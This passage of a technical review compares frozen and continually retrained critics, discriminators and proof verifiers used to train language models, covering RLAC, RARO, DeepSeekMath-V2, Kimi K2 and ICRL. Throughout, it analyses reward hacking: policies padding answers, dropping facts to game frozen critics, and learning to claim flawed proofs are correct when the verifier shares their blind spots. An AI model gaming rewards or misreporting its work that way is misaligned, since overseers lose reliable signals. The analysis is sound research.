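Wu and colleagues trained on biographies of 120 people and tested on 50 others. Their measure, FactScore, is the share of facts in a biography that a comparison with Wikipedia confirms. They compared RLAC with FactTune-FS, which checks every fact, and with training on ArmoRM, a frozen general-purpose reward model. These are the results for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B:

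| Method | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FactScore | Checks in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.51 | 11.97 | 0.653 | – |
| ArmoRM | 23.31 | 8.92 | 0.723 | – |
| FactTune-FS | 25.10 | 3.84 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.33 | 3.03 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

FactTune-FS needed 5.7 times as many checks as RLAC here and 4.4 times as many for four-sentence biographies. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, the ratios were 7.1 and 3.7. The ratio is larger for longer biographies because RLAC checks the same number of claims per biography whatever its length. These counts don't include the computation needed to run and train the critic.

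RLAC's lead in accuracy is small, and FactTune-FS produced a slightly larger number of correct facts. The validator and the final test both used FactScore, so a policy that exploited FactScore's errors would not have lost points for it.

On code, RLAC raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct over nine benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6. Training on a fixed set of test cases raised it to 55.9, and training with a frozen reward model raised it to 55.3. RLAC ran 192,000 test cases, while the fixed-set method ran 7.86 million. Most of this difference comes from RLAC training on 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000. Per problem, the fixed-set method ran about 3.7 times as many test cases as RLAC. Wu and colleagues note that running a test takes little compute, so the number of checks matters less for code than for facts.

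### RLAC with a frozen critic

Wu and colleagues also froze the critic while the policy trained. The validator still checked every claim. These are the results for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-4B:

| Condition | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
| Frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
| Updated critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |
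| Updated critic, validator gives random verdicts | 19.84 | 12.83 | 0.607 |

The policy achieved a higher FactScore with the frozen critic. Wu and colleagues discount this result because the policy achieved it partly by stating fewer facts, about 22 per biography compared with 26. But the policy also removed 69% of its incorrect facts with the frozen critic, compared with 60% with the updated one. Their conclusion that the policy makes no meaningful gain in accuracy without an updated critic is therefore too strong. Updating the critic mainly prevented the loss of correct facts.

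There is better evidence that the frozen critic became less useful. By late in training, only about 19% of the claims it flagged as false were actually false, compared with about 40% for the updated critic. In the test biographies, 17.5% of all facts were false, so flagging facts at random would have been right almost as often as the frozen critic and about half as often as the updated one. The comparison with random flagging is rough, because the flagged claims and the test biographies concern different people and possibly different model sizes.

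In the code experiment, the share of the frozen critic's test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the updated critic's share stayed above 39%. A policy that makes fewer errors could also lower this share, but the policy improved more with the updated critic. Its score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, rose from 91.5% to 93.3% with the updated critic and to 92.1% with the frozen one, a difference of only two problems.

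As in ECHO, the frozen critic was apparently the original open model, not trained for its task, so the updated critic had an advantage even before the policy changed. In the first rounds, RLAC's own critic flagged minor or imaginary errors, and Qwen3-8B's FactScore fell from 0.653 to 0.641 before rising.

### Why the signal from a discriminator fades

Poems and essays have no validator, but expert examples are plentiful. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2026) train a critic, called a discriminator, to recognise which answers come from the expert. They reward the policy for answers that the critic mistakes for the expert's.

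Suppose the discriminator sees one answer at a time, half of them from each source. Let p be the probability that the expert gives a certain answer, q the probability that the policy gives it, and D the discriminator's estimate that it came from the expert. The usual loss for such estimates is proportional to

−p log D − q log(1 − D)

Its slope is zero when p/D = q/(1 − D), which gives D = p/(p + q). If the policy matches the expert, p equals q for every answer, so the best possible D is always 1/2.

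In an invented example, the expert gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time:

| How often the policy gives A | Best D for A | Best D for B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 75% | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The difference in the last column moves the policy towards A. It vanishes only when the policy has nothing left to learn from the expert, which would be harmless if the verdicts contained no noise. But Cai and colleagues' critic gives a verdict of "expert" or "policy", and at D = 1/2 it picks between them at random. If five of eight equally good answers pass by chance, training reinforces those five and weakens the other three. The noise starts to dominate before the policy reaches the expert's level, because the useful difference is already small by then.

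### Comparing two answers, with ties

Cai and colleagues' method, RARO, shows the critic an expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question. The critic picks the one it takes to be the expert's or declares a tie. For mathematics, the rewards are:

| Verdict | Critic earns | Policy earns |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

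A critic that would pick correctly with probability c has an expected reward of c if it chooses and 0.55 if it declares a tie, so it does better to declare a tie when c is below 0.55. If the policy matches the expert and the critic always declares a tie, every answer receives 0.6 and training does not change the policy. Ties therefore remove the noise without restoring the signal. Comparing pairs does not restore it either. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best score for paired comparisons is log(p/q) plus a constant for each prompt, which is the same for every answer to a given prompt when p equals q.

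On DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems with known answers, a 7-billion-parameter policy trained with RARO scored 57.5%. The best other method that did not use the answer key scored 49.3%, and training with the key scored 66.2%. On poetry, GPT-5 judged the RARO policy's poem better than the published one 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% for a policy trained by ordinary fine-tuning on the published poems.

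To see what kept training stable, Cai and colleagues removed one component at a time from a 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath:

| Version | Accuracy | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% | Steady improvement |
| No ties | 38.6% | – |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9% | Policy's reward varied much more |
| Critic gives a verdict without reasoning first | 35.9% | Critic always declared a tie |
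| No old answers in the critic's training | 35.4% | Rewards swung after about 300 steps, then critic always declared a tie |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the 2.7-point effect of ties could be due to chance. The effect of old answers is clearer. Normally, half of the critic's training prompts contain earlier answers by the policy. Without them, the policy could cycle through a few tricks, reusing each one once the critic could no longer detect it.

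Ties can also hide a weak critic. After about 150 steps, the critic declared a tie in roughly 70% of comparisons, although the final policy solved only 41% of test problems. Many of these ties were probably between a right answer and a wrong one. A wrong answer can even earn a higher reward than a right one. An answer identical to the expert's will usually earn 0.6, while a different answer that fools the critic earns 1, so wrong answers that never produce a tie earn more on average if they fool the critic more than 60% of the time.

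Stability also depended on the task. On poetry, the rewards of both the policy and the critic swung back and forth, though the policy's validation score rose overall.

### A frozen discriminator overshoots

In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared a co-trained critic with a frozen one that had first been trained on the policy's own outputs, a comparison missing from ECHO and RLAC. They trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat from its text alone. After fine-tuning the policy for one pass through the data, they trained a discriminator on the policy's outputs for two passes, froze it and used its score as the reward. After about 300 steps, the policy began to write excessively long responses of up to 1,300 tokens, unlike GPT-5-Chat's. They saw no such exploitation when they updated the discriminator throughout training. Lack of training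 cannot explain the frozen critic's failure, though the evidence is a single comparison of response lengths.

A frozen discriminator becomes outdated even if it was perfect when training began, because it measures how the expert differs from the starting policy. Suppose that 80% of the expert's answers are long, compared with 50% of the starting policy's. The ideal score is then log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 for a long answer and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 for a short one. A frozen discriminator still scores long answers higher after the policy has passed 80%, so without a strong enough KL penalty, the policy ends up writing almost nothing else. If the discriminator is updated, short answers score higher once the policy passes 80%. When 95% of the policy's answers are long, for example, a long answer scores log(0.8/0.95) = −0.17 and a short one log(0.2/0.05) = 1.39.

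A discriminator updated only on the newest answers stops detecting earlier faults, which the policy may return to. Ma and colleagues replaced half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from earlier in training. The policy's results improved by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points on average, and the discriminator's accuracy dropped below chance once instead of six times. The old comparisons make the discriminator's score slightly out of date but less dependent on the latest batch.

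### Real faults and differences in style

A validator rewards the critic only for faults that the validator can confirm, whereas a discriminator earns reward from any difference that reveals whether the expert or the policy wrote a solution. If an expert ends every proof with "as required" and the policy does not, the discriminator can identify the expert without reading the mathematics. The policy then gains by copying the phrase, and training puts little pressure on the discriminator to detect logical errors until the phrase stops working. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this by including both styles among the solutions the critic learns to approve and among those it learns to reject. The critic learns to approve policy solutions whose final answer agrees with the expert's, and to reject expert solutions into which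 the researchers have inserted errors.

A discriminator also rewards a policy for matching the expert's faults. If the expert makes a certain mistake in 20% of answers and the policy makes it in only 5%, the mistake is evidence that an answer came from the expert, so the ideal discriminator will give higher scores to answers containing it. A validator doesn't score answers by their resemblance to the expert's, so it can reward a policy for surpassing the expert.

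### When the validator is wrong or cannot check

RLAC's policy ended slightly worse than it began when the validator gave random verdicts. Systematic errors may be more harmful, because the critic can learn to look for them. Suppose a validator wrongly rejects 2% of true facts, perhaps because Wikipedia omits them, and a biography contains 27 facts, all true. A critic that names facts at random wins 2% of the time. A critic that has learned to predict the errors wins whenever the biography contains at least one fact the validator would reject, which happens 1 − 0.98²⁷ ≈ 42% of the time if the errors are independent. The policy would then learn to leave out true but obscure facts.

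The validator can also make the opposite error and accept a false claim. The critic then gets no reward for flagging that claim and learns to flag others instead, while the policy gets no training signal to correct it. Both models can stabilize in this pattern, and training the critic longer against the same validator will not fix it.

RLAC's code validator probably makes more errors than its reported accuracy suggests. It compares a program's output with that of a reference solution written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. Wu and colleagues kept the reference solutions that were 99.7% accurate on the original test cases, but the critic searches for unusual inputs that those tests may not cover, where a reference solution is more likely to be wrong. The same model was also the starting policy in one of the experiments, so the policy's program and the reference solution may share a mistake. Their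 outputs would then match, and the validator would miss the error.

A validator cannot catch some faults. RLAC's critic can flag only false statements that appear in a biography, so the policy is not penalized for leaving out something important, and a vague sentence is safer than a precise one. In the frozen-critic experiment, the policy did state fewer facts.

Without a validator, developers need another source of labels. *SPC* (2025) trains a second model to turn correct reasoning steps into wrong ones. The critic loses a point when it misses such an error, and the second model gains one. The location of each error is known, but planted errors may differ from the policy's own. DeepSeekMath-V2 labels difficult proofs automatically by running its verifier many times. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a judge that may be weaker than either. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large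 Models* (2026) warns that a critic and a policy that adapt to each other without outside evidence can settle on shared shortcuts. The critic's reward may then look good even though the policy has stopped improving.

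## A proof verifier retrained as proofs get harder

RLAC uses a program to check its critic's accusations, but no program can check a mathematical proof written in ordinary language, and proof assistants such as Lean can check one only after someone translates it into formal code. A critic for ordinary proofs therefore has to find the faults itself. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained such a verifier and retrained it over several rounds as the policy, a proof writer, improved. They wanted to maintain the generation-verification gap, which is how much better a model is at checking proofs than at writing them. If the gap closes, the verifier passes flawed proofs and its scores no longer help the writer improve.

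### Expert scores and the first verifier

The team collected 17,503 competition problems, and a general reasoning model wrote proofs for them. Mathematicians then scored a sample of these proofs on three levels:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omitted details
- 0 for a fatal error or a serious gap

The verifier sees the problem and the proof but no reference solution. It describes any faults it finds and gives a score. Its reward is

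R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

Here s′ is the verifier's score, s is the experts' score, and R_format is 1 if the response has the required form and 0 if not. If the experts gave a proof 0 and the verifier gives it 0.5, the verifier earns half the reward.

The reward depends only on the verifier's score, not on its reasons. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero, and the experts scored the proof 0. A verifier that misses this error, objects to a valid induction step instead, and also scores the proof 0 earns the full reward.

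Other models often reject a proof without identifying what is wrong with it. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 888 proofs that experts had analysed in detail. When they counted a rejection only if its reasons matched the experts' analysis, the share of invalid proofs that the models correctly rejected fell by 12.3 percentage points on average. For GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, it fell from 73.3% to 55.1%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections had wrong or incomplete reasons.

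### A second model to check the reported faults

Shao and colleagues addressed this with a meta-verifier, a model that judges the verifier's analysis by checking whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the verifier's score. Experts scored a set of analyses 0, 0.5 or 1, and the meta-verifier was trained to predict those scores. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating.

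On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average quality rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores were as accurate as before. But the verifier had been trained to raise these ratings, so some of the gain could come from exploiting the meta-verifier. Shao and colleagues report no expert ratings of the same analyses.

The meta-verifier also does nothing about missed faults. Its instructions tell it to accept the fault-finding in any analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof contains obvious errors. For a flawed proof that the experts scored 0.5, the rewards are:

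| What the verifier does | Reward for the score alone | Reward with the meta-verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Names the real fault and gives 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Invents a fault and gives 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Reports no fault and gives 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A verifier that couldn't find a suspected fault used to earn more reward by inventing one, but now earns more by approving the proof. Only the experts' score still penalises a missed fault, so the reward depends on that score being right.

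Kong and colleagues trained a verifier with a stricter kind of meta-verification. Their meta-verifier compares each analysis with an expert's, so it can penalise missed faults as well as invented ones. They added one component at a time and tested each version on 94 held-out proofs:

| Version of the verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
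| Rewarded for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Rewarded for the verdict and the reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| With more expert labels on difficult proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| With repaired proofs added as valid examples | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Accepting a proof only if eight analyses all accept it | 79.4% | 85.0% |

Rewarding the verifier's reasons made it reject 4.8 points more of the invalid proofs. That is fewer than five proofs, so it is weak evidence for meta-verification. The balance of the training data had a larger effect. Most of the difficult proofs were invalid, and training on them made the verifier reject too many valid proofs until the researchers added about 1,200 repaired ones.

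### Training the proof writer

In each round, Shao and colleagues trained the verifier first. The writer then started from the verifier's weights and used GRPO to raise the verifier's score. When they asked the writer to assess its own proof in the same response, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore rewarded the self-assessment too:

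R_format × [0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × q]

In this formula s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the writer gives itself, and q is the meta-verification rating of the self-assessment. If q is 1, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

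The writer gets a higher reward for admitting a fault than for hiding it, and the highest reward for repairing it, but only if the verifier finds the fault. If the verifier misses a fatal flaw and gives the proof a score of 1, a writer that claims the proof is perfect gets 1.00, while a writer that admits the flaw and scores itself 0 gets 0.76. The writer then learns to overlook the same flaws as the verifier.

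### Labelling new proofs without experts

As the writer improves, it produces proofs whose flaws the verifier may miss in a single attempt. These are useful examples for retraining, but they need labels, and experts take longer to label them as the errors become subtler. Shao and colleagues first helped the experts by showing them several of the verifier's analyses for each proof. They then automated the process, on the grounds that more analyses are more likely to catch a real flaw and that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. It works as follows:

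1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of the proof.
2. The model checks each analysis that reports a fault m times. The analysis counts as confirmed if most of the checks agree with it.
3. The procedure takes the lowest score that any analysis gave. If at least k analyses with that score are confirmed, it becomes the proof's label.
4. If no analysis has a confirmed fault, the label is 1.
5. In all other cases, the developers discard the proof or send it to experts.

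Shao and colleagues don't give values for n, m and k, so this example uses invented ones: n = 16, m = 5 and k = 2. Suppose ten analyses find no fault, four give the proof 0.5 and two give it 0. Each of the six analyses that found a fault gets five checks. If the checks confirm both analyses that gave 0, the label is 0. If they confirm none of the six, the label is 1. If they confirm only one of the two analyses that gave 0, the proof gets no automatic label.

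Repetition can make a weak verifier much more sensitive. If each analysis finds a real flaw with probability 0.3, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of sixteen finds it is

1 − 0.7¹⁶ = 0.997

The chance that at least two analyses find the flaw is 0.974. With k = 2, if only one analysis finds the flaw and the checks confirm that analysis, the proof goes to the experts or is discarded instead of being passed as sound.

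In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced all human ones. Shao and colleagues write that these labels agreed well with expert judgements in quality checks, but they give no figures. Labelling by repeated checks has some independent support. *Pessimistic verification* rejects a proof if any of several checks finds an error. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) reviewed by hand the proofs that were labelled correct in the dataset but rejected by this method. With GPT-5 mini or stronger models, most of these rejections identified critical errors that the human annotators had missed. Smaller models rejected many proofs without good reason.

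### A flaw that every analysis misses

The calculation above assumes that the sixteen analyses are independent, but they all come from the same model. If that model has learned a theorem without one of its conditions, every analysis may accept a proof that applies the theorem where that condition fails. Each analysis then has a 0 chance of finding the flaw, so the chance that at least one of the sixteen finds it is 1 − 1¹⁶ = 0.

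An average detection rate hides this problem. In the first column of the next table, one analysis finds 30% of the flaws on average, just as before, but a fifth of the flawed proofs have a flaw that no analysis can find. In the second column, the writer has learned to avoid nine-tenths of the flaws that the verifier can find:

| Per 1,000 new proofs (invented) | Early writer | Improved writer |
|---|---|---|
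| Sound | 500 | 860 |
| Flaw that each analysis finds with probability 0.375 | 400 | 40 |
| Flaw that no analysis finds | 100 | 100 |
| Share of flaws found by one analysis | 30% | 11% |
| Share of flaws found by sixteen analyses | 80% | 29% |
| Share of "1" labels that are wrong | 17% | 10% |

Sixty-four analyses would find hardly any more flaws than sixteen. The labels look more accurate for the improved writer only because more of its proofs are sound. The verifier now misses most of the remaining flaws.

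Retraining on these labels can teach the verifier to pass flawed proofs, much as RLAC's critic learns to ignore false claims that its validator accepts. The verifier earns the full reward for passing the 100 proofs with hidden flaws and nothing for scoring them 0. The writer also earns the full reward for such proofs, so training can make them more common.

Automatic labels can still teach the verifier a lot. They reward the few analyses that find a difficult flaw, so the verifier may go from finding a flaw in 30% of attempts to finding it nearly every time. Practice on such flaws might also help it find others that it used to miss. But the labels can't show whether this has happened, because they count any flaw that the verifier still misses as absent. To find out, experts would have to label a sample of the proofs that passed every analysis.

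### Evidence that repeated checks share blind spots

On research papers with known errors, repeated checking finds fewer errors than the ideal calculation predicts. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error. About 40% of the known errors were not reported in any of eight runs with GPT-5.4 mini.

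GPT-5.5 was also tested on 16 proofs of research-level problems, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. One run found 54% of the errors, and further runs added almost nothing. If the runs had been independent, two would have found 79%. Having the model first rewrite each proof as short, self-contained steps and then check each step separately helped more than repeating runs. With this method, it found 66% of the errors in one run and 71% with repeated runs. These percentages are rough because there were only 24 errors.

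A second model can also find flaws that the first one misses. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a proof-writing system at NVIDIA from three versions of the open model Nemotron 3 Ultra: the original, one fine-tuned on example proofs and analyses, and one trained by reinforcement learning to write proofs. They tested all three as verifiers on 300 proofs, with eight judgements from each. A jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 decided which proofs were correct.

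| Who must accept the proof unanimously | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement-trained model | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuned model | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Fine-tuned and reinforcement-trained models | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| All three models | 1.1% | 82.9% |

The fine-tuned model accepted eight incorrect proofs, and the reinforcement-trained model rejected six of them. The other two passed all 24 judgements. One had only a minor formal gap, but the other used an invalid symmetry argument to reach a conclusion that a counterexample refutes. The three verifiers are closely related because both trained versions started from the original.

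This rule also rejects 81% of correct proofs. That is tolerable in a search, because a rejected proof can still be revised, while accepting a wrong proof ends the search. The trained verifiers have a lower error rate among the proofs they accept, but they are not necessarily better overall. The original model scores 0.46 on Youden's index and the fine-tuned one scores 0.26, because the fine-tuned model rejects so many correct proofs. The researchers chose the 300 proofs partly by the trained verifiers' scores, so the comparison may not hold for proofs in general.

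The jury may have blind spots too. At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), official graders gave the NVIDIA system 30 points out of 42, one more than the gold-medal cutoff. Both the system's verifier and the jury had estimated about 32. This overestimate was small, but in both cases it came entirely from the same two problems, on which each submitted proof earned one point. Moshkov and colleagues attribute it to a "shared blind spot" in model-based verification.

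Labels from outside the model avoid this circularity. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses supervision grounded in Lean to train verifiers of ordinary-language proofs. The main limitation is coverage. Barkallah and colleagues note that the formal libraries needed for modern research mathematics are far from complete.

### Results graded by experts and by the verifier

Shao and colleagues report some results that human experts graded and others that their own final verifier graded. The expert-graded competition results are:

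| Competition | Fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO) 2024 | 4 of 6, plus partial credit on one | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024, for North American undergraduates | 11 of 12, with minor errors on the other | 98.3% |

The first two results are at gold-medal level. The Putnam score was 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human participant. To reach these results, the system started with 64 proofs per problem and wrote 64 analyses of each. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 analyses.

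Experts could therefore test whether the verifier's approval was justified. The solved problems had proofs that passed all 64 analyses, and on the others the model usually identified the real faults in its proofs. This is good evidence that the verifier works on competition problems. But the model failed to fully solve only four of the 24 problems, so there were few chances to see whether the verifier would approve a flawed proof.

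The verifier itself graded two other tests. On 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school competition, it rated proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2 above those by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 31 problems proposed for the 2024 IMO, the ratings rose as the writer revised its proofs up to seven times. In both tests, the writer had an advantage because it had been trained to get high ratings from this family of verifiers.

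The choice of grading rule can change a score considerably. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) compared model grading with expert grading of DeepSeekMath-V2 on the harder half of IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 proof problems. Averaging the model's grades gave a score of 73.8, 11.9 points above the expert rating. A stricter rule gave 57.7, 4.2 points below it.

### No comparison with a frozen verifier

Shao and colleagues don't report a run in which the verifier stayed frozen while the writer kept improving, and they don't compare verifiers from different rounds on the same proofs. Their competition results depend on the search, the expert labels and the writer's training as well as on retraining the verifier, so the results can't show how much the retraining contributed.

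As with ECHO, a fair test needs a second verifier, trained for as long as the final one but only on early proofs. If the final verifier agreed with expert labels on the final writer's proofs more often than the second did, the likely reason would be its newer training data. To find out whether the final verifier also works better as a reward, researchers would have to train the same writer separately against each verifier.

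Later projects have reused parts of the method. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* adopted the cycle of writing, checking and revising proofs at test time. Moshkov and colleagues kept the reward for proofs but dropped the one for self-assessment, changing the weights from 0.76 and 0.24 to 1 and 0. They trained their writer on 9,597 problems and describe no retraining of the judge that supplied the reward. The reward rose quickly, and so did the scores that GPT-5.5 gave the writer on 133 separate problems. A frozen judge may therefore be enough for a limited period of training, although GPT-5.5 could share some of the judge's errors.

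The Chinese company MiniMax had a worse experience. Its paper *MaxProof* reports that verifiers that write out their judgements give unstable rewards, and that the policy amplifies this instability until training collapses. MiniMax therefore prioritizes avoiding false approvals over average accuracy, even if the verifier rejects more proofs that are sound. Simple rules also give a score of zero to abnormal outputs, such as excessively long solutions, before they reach the verifier.

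## One model as both writer and judge

DeepSeekMath-V2's proof writer starts each round from the verifier's weights, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex uses the same model to write code and review it. With a shared model, developers don't need a second one, and the judge benefits from whatever the writer learns. But the judge may also share the writer's misconceptions. Kimi K2 and ICRL both take this risk. K2's critic ranks answers, while ICRL's writes comments.

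### How Kimi K2 ranks its own answers

Bai, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi K2*, describe a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In much of its reinforcement learning, an external check such as an answer key or a set of software tests supplied the reward. Creative writing and open-ended questions have no such check, so there K2 judged its own answers:

1. Before reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on preference datasets teaches K2 to act as a critic.
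2. K2 writes several answers to the same prompt.
3. The critic compares the answers two at a time against written rubrics, and the comparisons give a ranking.
4. Training makes the higher-ranked answers more probable.
5. Meanwhile, the critic keeps training on the current policy's answers to tasks with checkable results.

The core rubrics cover clarity and relevance, conversational fluency, and an objective tone. Two further rules target opening with praise for the user or the question and explaining why the answer is good, because either could win a comparison without improving the answer. Human annotators wrote additional rubrics for particular kinds of prompts. Some rubrics can be mandatory, but the critic may weigh the others against its own preferences.

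Like GRPO, K2's training algorithm subtracts the average reward of all answers to the same prompt from each answer's reward. Bai and colleagues don't specify how a ranking becomes a reward, so this example assumes the reward is the share of comparisons an answer wins. Four answers need six pairwise comparisons, and a clear ranking gives rewards of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Subtracting the average of 0.5 leaves +0.50, +0.17, −0.17 and −0.50.

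A general preference for K2's answers over other models' therefore does no harm. But if the critic prefers short, decisive answers, that preference helps determine which of the four wins. The next version of K2 then writes more such answers, and if the critic shares its weights, the critic's preference may shift too. A ranking also produces a winner even when all four answers are bad.

### Does judgement carry over from mathematics to writing?

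Bai and colleagues update the critic using what they call "verifiable signals". For example, if K2 writes two solutions to a mathematics problem and only one matches the answer key, the critic could train to prefer that one. Because the answers come from the current policy and the labels come from outside the model, the updates address distribution shift on checkable tasks. The report doesn't specify the training formula, how often the critic is updated, or whether the writer and critic keep identical weights throughout.

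For subjective tasks, the method assumes that skill in judging carries over. This is plausible for skills such as noticing a contradiction or checking that an answer covers every part of a request. It is less plausible for deciding whether a condolence letter is tactful, since mathematics problems give no practice in judging tact.

Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may lead K2 to overstate its certainty on ambiguous questions, because they penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong" and reward a single clear recommendation. Training the critic on checkable tasks may also fail to correct this, since a problem with one right answer teaches the critic little about when doubt is appropriate.

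The evidence for carry-over is the finished model's results. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2.0, where another language model judges the answers, K2 had a win rate of 85.0%, compared with 72.8% for the next best model in the comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash. In July 2025, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on LMSYS Arena, based on more than 3,000 blind user votes. The votes are better evidence, because a model judge might share K2's tastes.

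Both results also reflect K2's original training, its fine-tuning and all its other rewards. Bai and colleagues report no measurement of the critic's accuracy and no run with a frozen critic, so we don't know how much the updates contributed. A direct test would be to have people rank K2's answers to subjective prompts at several points in training, then compare their rankings with those of the updated critic and of a copy frozen before reinforcement learning. If the updated critic agreed with people no more often than the frozen one, its practice on checkable tasks would not have carried over to subjective ones.

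*Kimi K2.5* (2026) applies such critics more widely but does not settle the question. It describes a later model in a series that has since reached *Kimi K3* (2026). Its developers call the critics generative reward models and use them for chat, coding agents, search agents, and the documents or web pages that agents produce. Where a task has a verified reward, the critic's assessment supplements it and covers qualities such as relevance, level of detail and appearance. To limit exploitation, the developers use several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task. This makes it harder for the policy to exploit a quirk of one rubric, but a misconception in the critic would affect its judgments under all of them.

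In describing these reward models, the developers don't say whether the models were updated continuously, as K2's critic was, and they don't include a comparison with a frozen critic. For one set of tasks, synthetic visual puzzles, they used Kimi K2, a predecessor of the policy, as the verifier.

### ICRL: one set of weights, two prompts

In *ICRL*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to solve problems and to comment on its own failures. Both roles share the same network throughout training, and only the prompt determines which one the model plays. ECHO also starts its policy and critic as copies of one model but then updates them separately.

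The solver attempts a task, and the environment or an answer key scores the attempt. If the attempt fails, the critic reads it and writes a comment with a few tips, and the solver starts again with the comment in its prompt. The critic's reward is 1 if the second attempt succeeds and the change in score otherwise. On the shopping task WebShop, for example, a comment that takes the score from 0.4 to 0.7 earns a reward of 0.3. When Lin and colleagues calculate the weights for GRPO, they compare comments only with other comments, and attempts only with other attempts, because repairing a failed attempt is a different task from solving a problem.

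They want the solver to succeed without tips, so they remove the comment from the prompt before training on the second attempt. Each token then gets the weight

w = (probability of the token without the comment) / (probability of the token with the comment)

with an upper limit of 2. In one example, the critic advises the solver to cool an apple in the fridge instead of the sink. Suppose the solver chooses "fridge" with probability 0.9 after reading this and 0.3 without it. That token gets a weight of 0.33, while a token that is equally probable either way gets a weight of 1. The solver thus learns most slowly from the very choices that the comment changed, which is the price of not training it to act as if it had read advice it will no longer receive. Dropping the weights lowered the average result from 69.8 to 67.8, so the caution seems worthwhile.

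These are the average scores without any comments at test time:

| Tasks and model | GRPO, no critic | Critique-GRPO | ICRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household, shopping and search tasks, Qwen3-4B | 49.2 | 55.9 | 57.0 |
| Household, shopping and search tasks, Qwen3-8B | 52.8 | 56.6 | 57.8 |
| Five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B | 68.3 | 73.3 | 75.3 |

Critique-GRPO comes closest to a frozen-critic condition, since Lin and colleagues describe it as relying on a static critic. But it also differs from ICRL in how the policy learns from revisions, so ICRL's lead of one to two points can't be attributed to updating the critic. None of the ablations freezes only the critic.

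### Swapping in a frozen critic at test time

Lin and colleagues did compare their critic with larger frozen ones after training. They kept the trained 8-billion-parameter solver and changed only the model that commented on its failures:

| Critic | ALFWorld success | WebShop success | Tokens per comment (ALFWorld, WebShop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, first attempt only | 90.5% | 76.0% | – |
| OSS-20B, frozen | 95.0% | 79.0% | 922, 975 |
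| Qwen3-32B, frozen | 94.5% | 80.0% | 527, 418 |
| ICRL's own critic, 8B | 95.0% | 78.5% | 57, 94 |

The shared critic did about as well as the frozen critics, with far shorter comments. The frozen critics had not been trained on these environments, so the comparison reflects both model size and training for the task. It does not include the original Qwen3-8B as critic or a second attempt with no comment, which would show what training the critic achieved.

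The shared critic, an 8-billion-parameter model, wrote comments that led to success on 47% of the failed household tasks but only 10% of the failed shopping tasks. Comments from Qwen3-32B led to success on only 17% of the failed shopping tasks, so most of them were hard for a larger model too. The 10% rate is therefore weak evidence that the shared model cannot explain its own mistakes.

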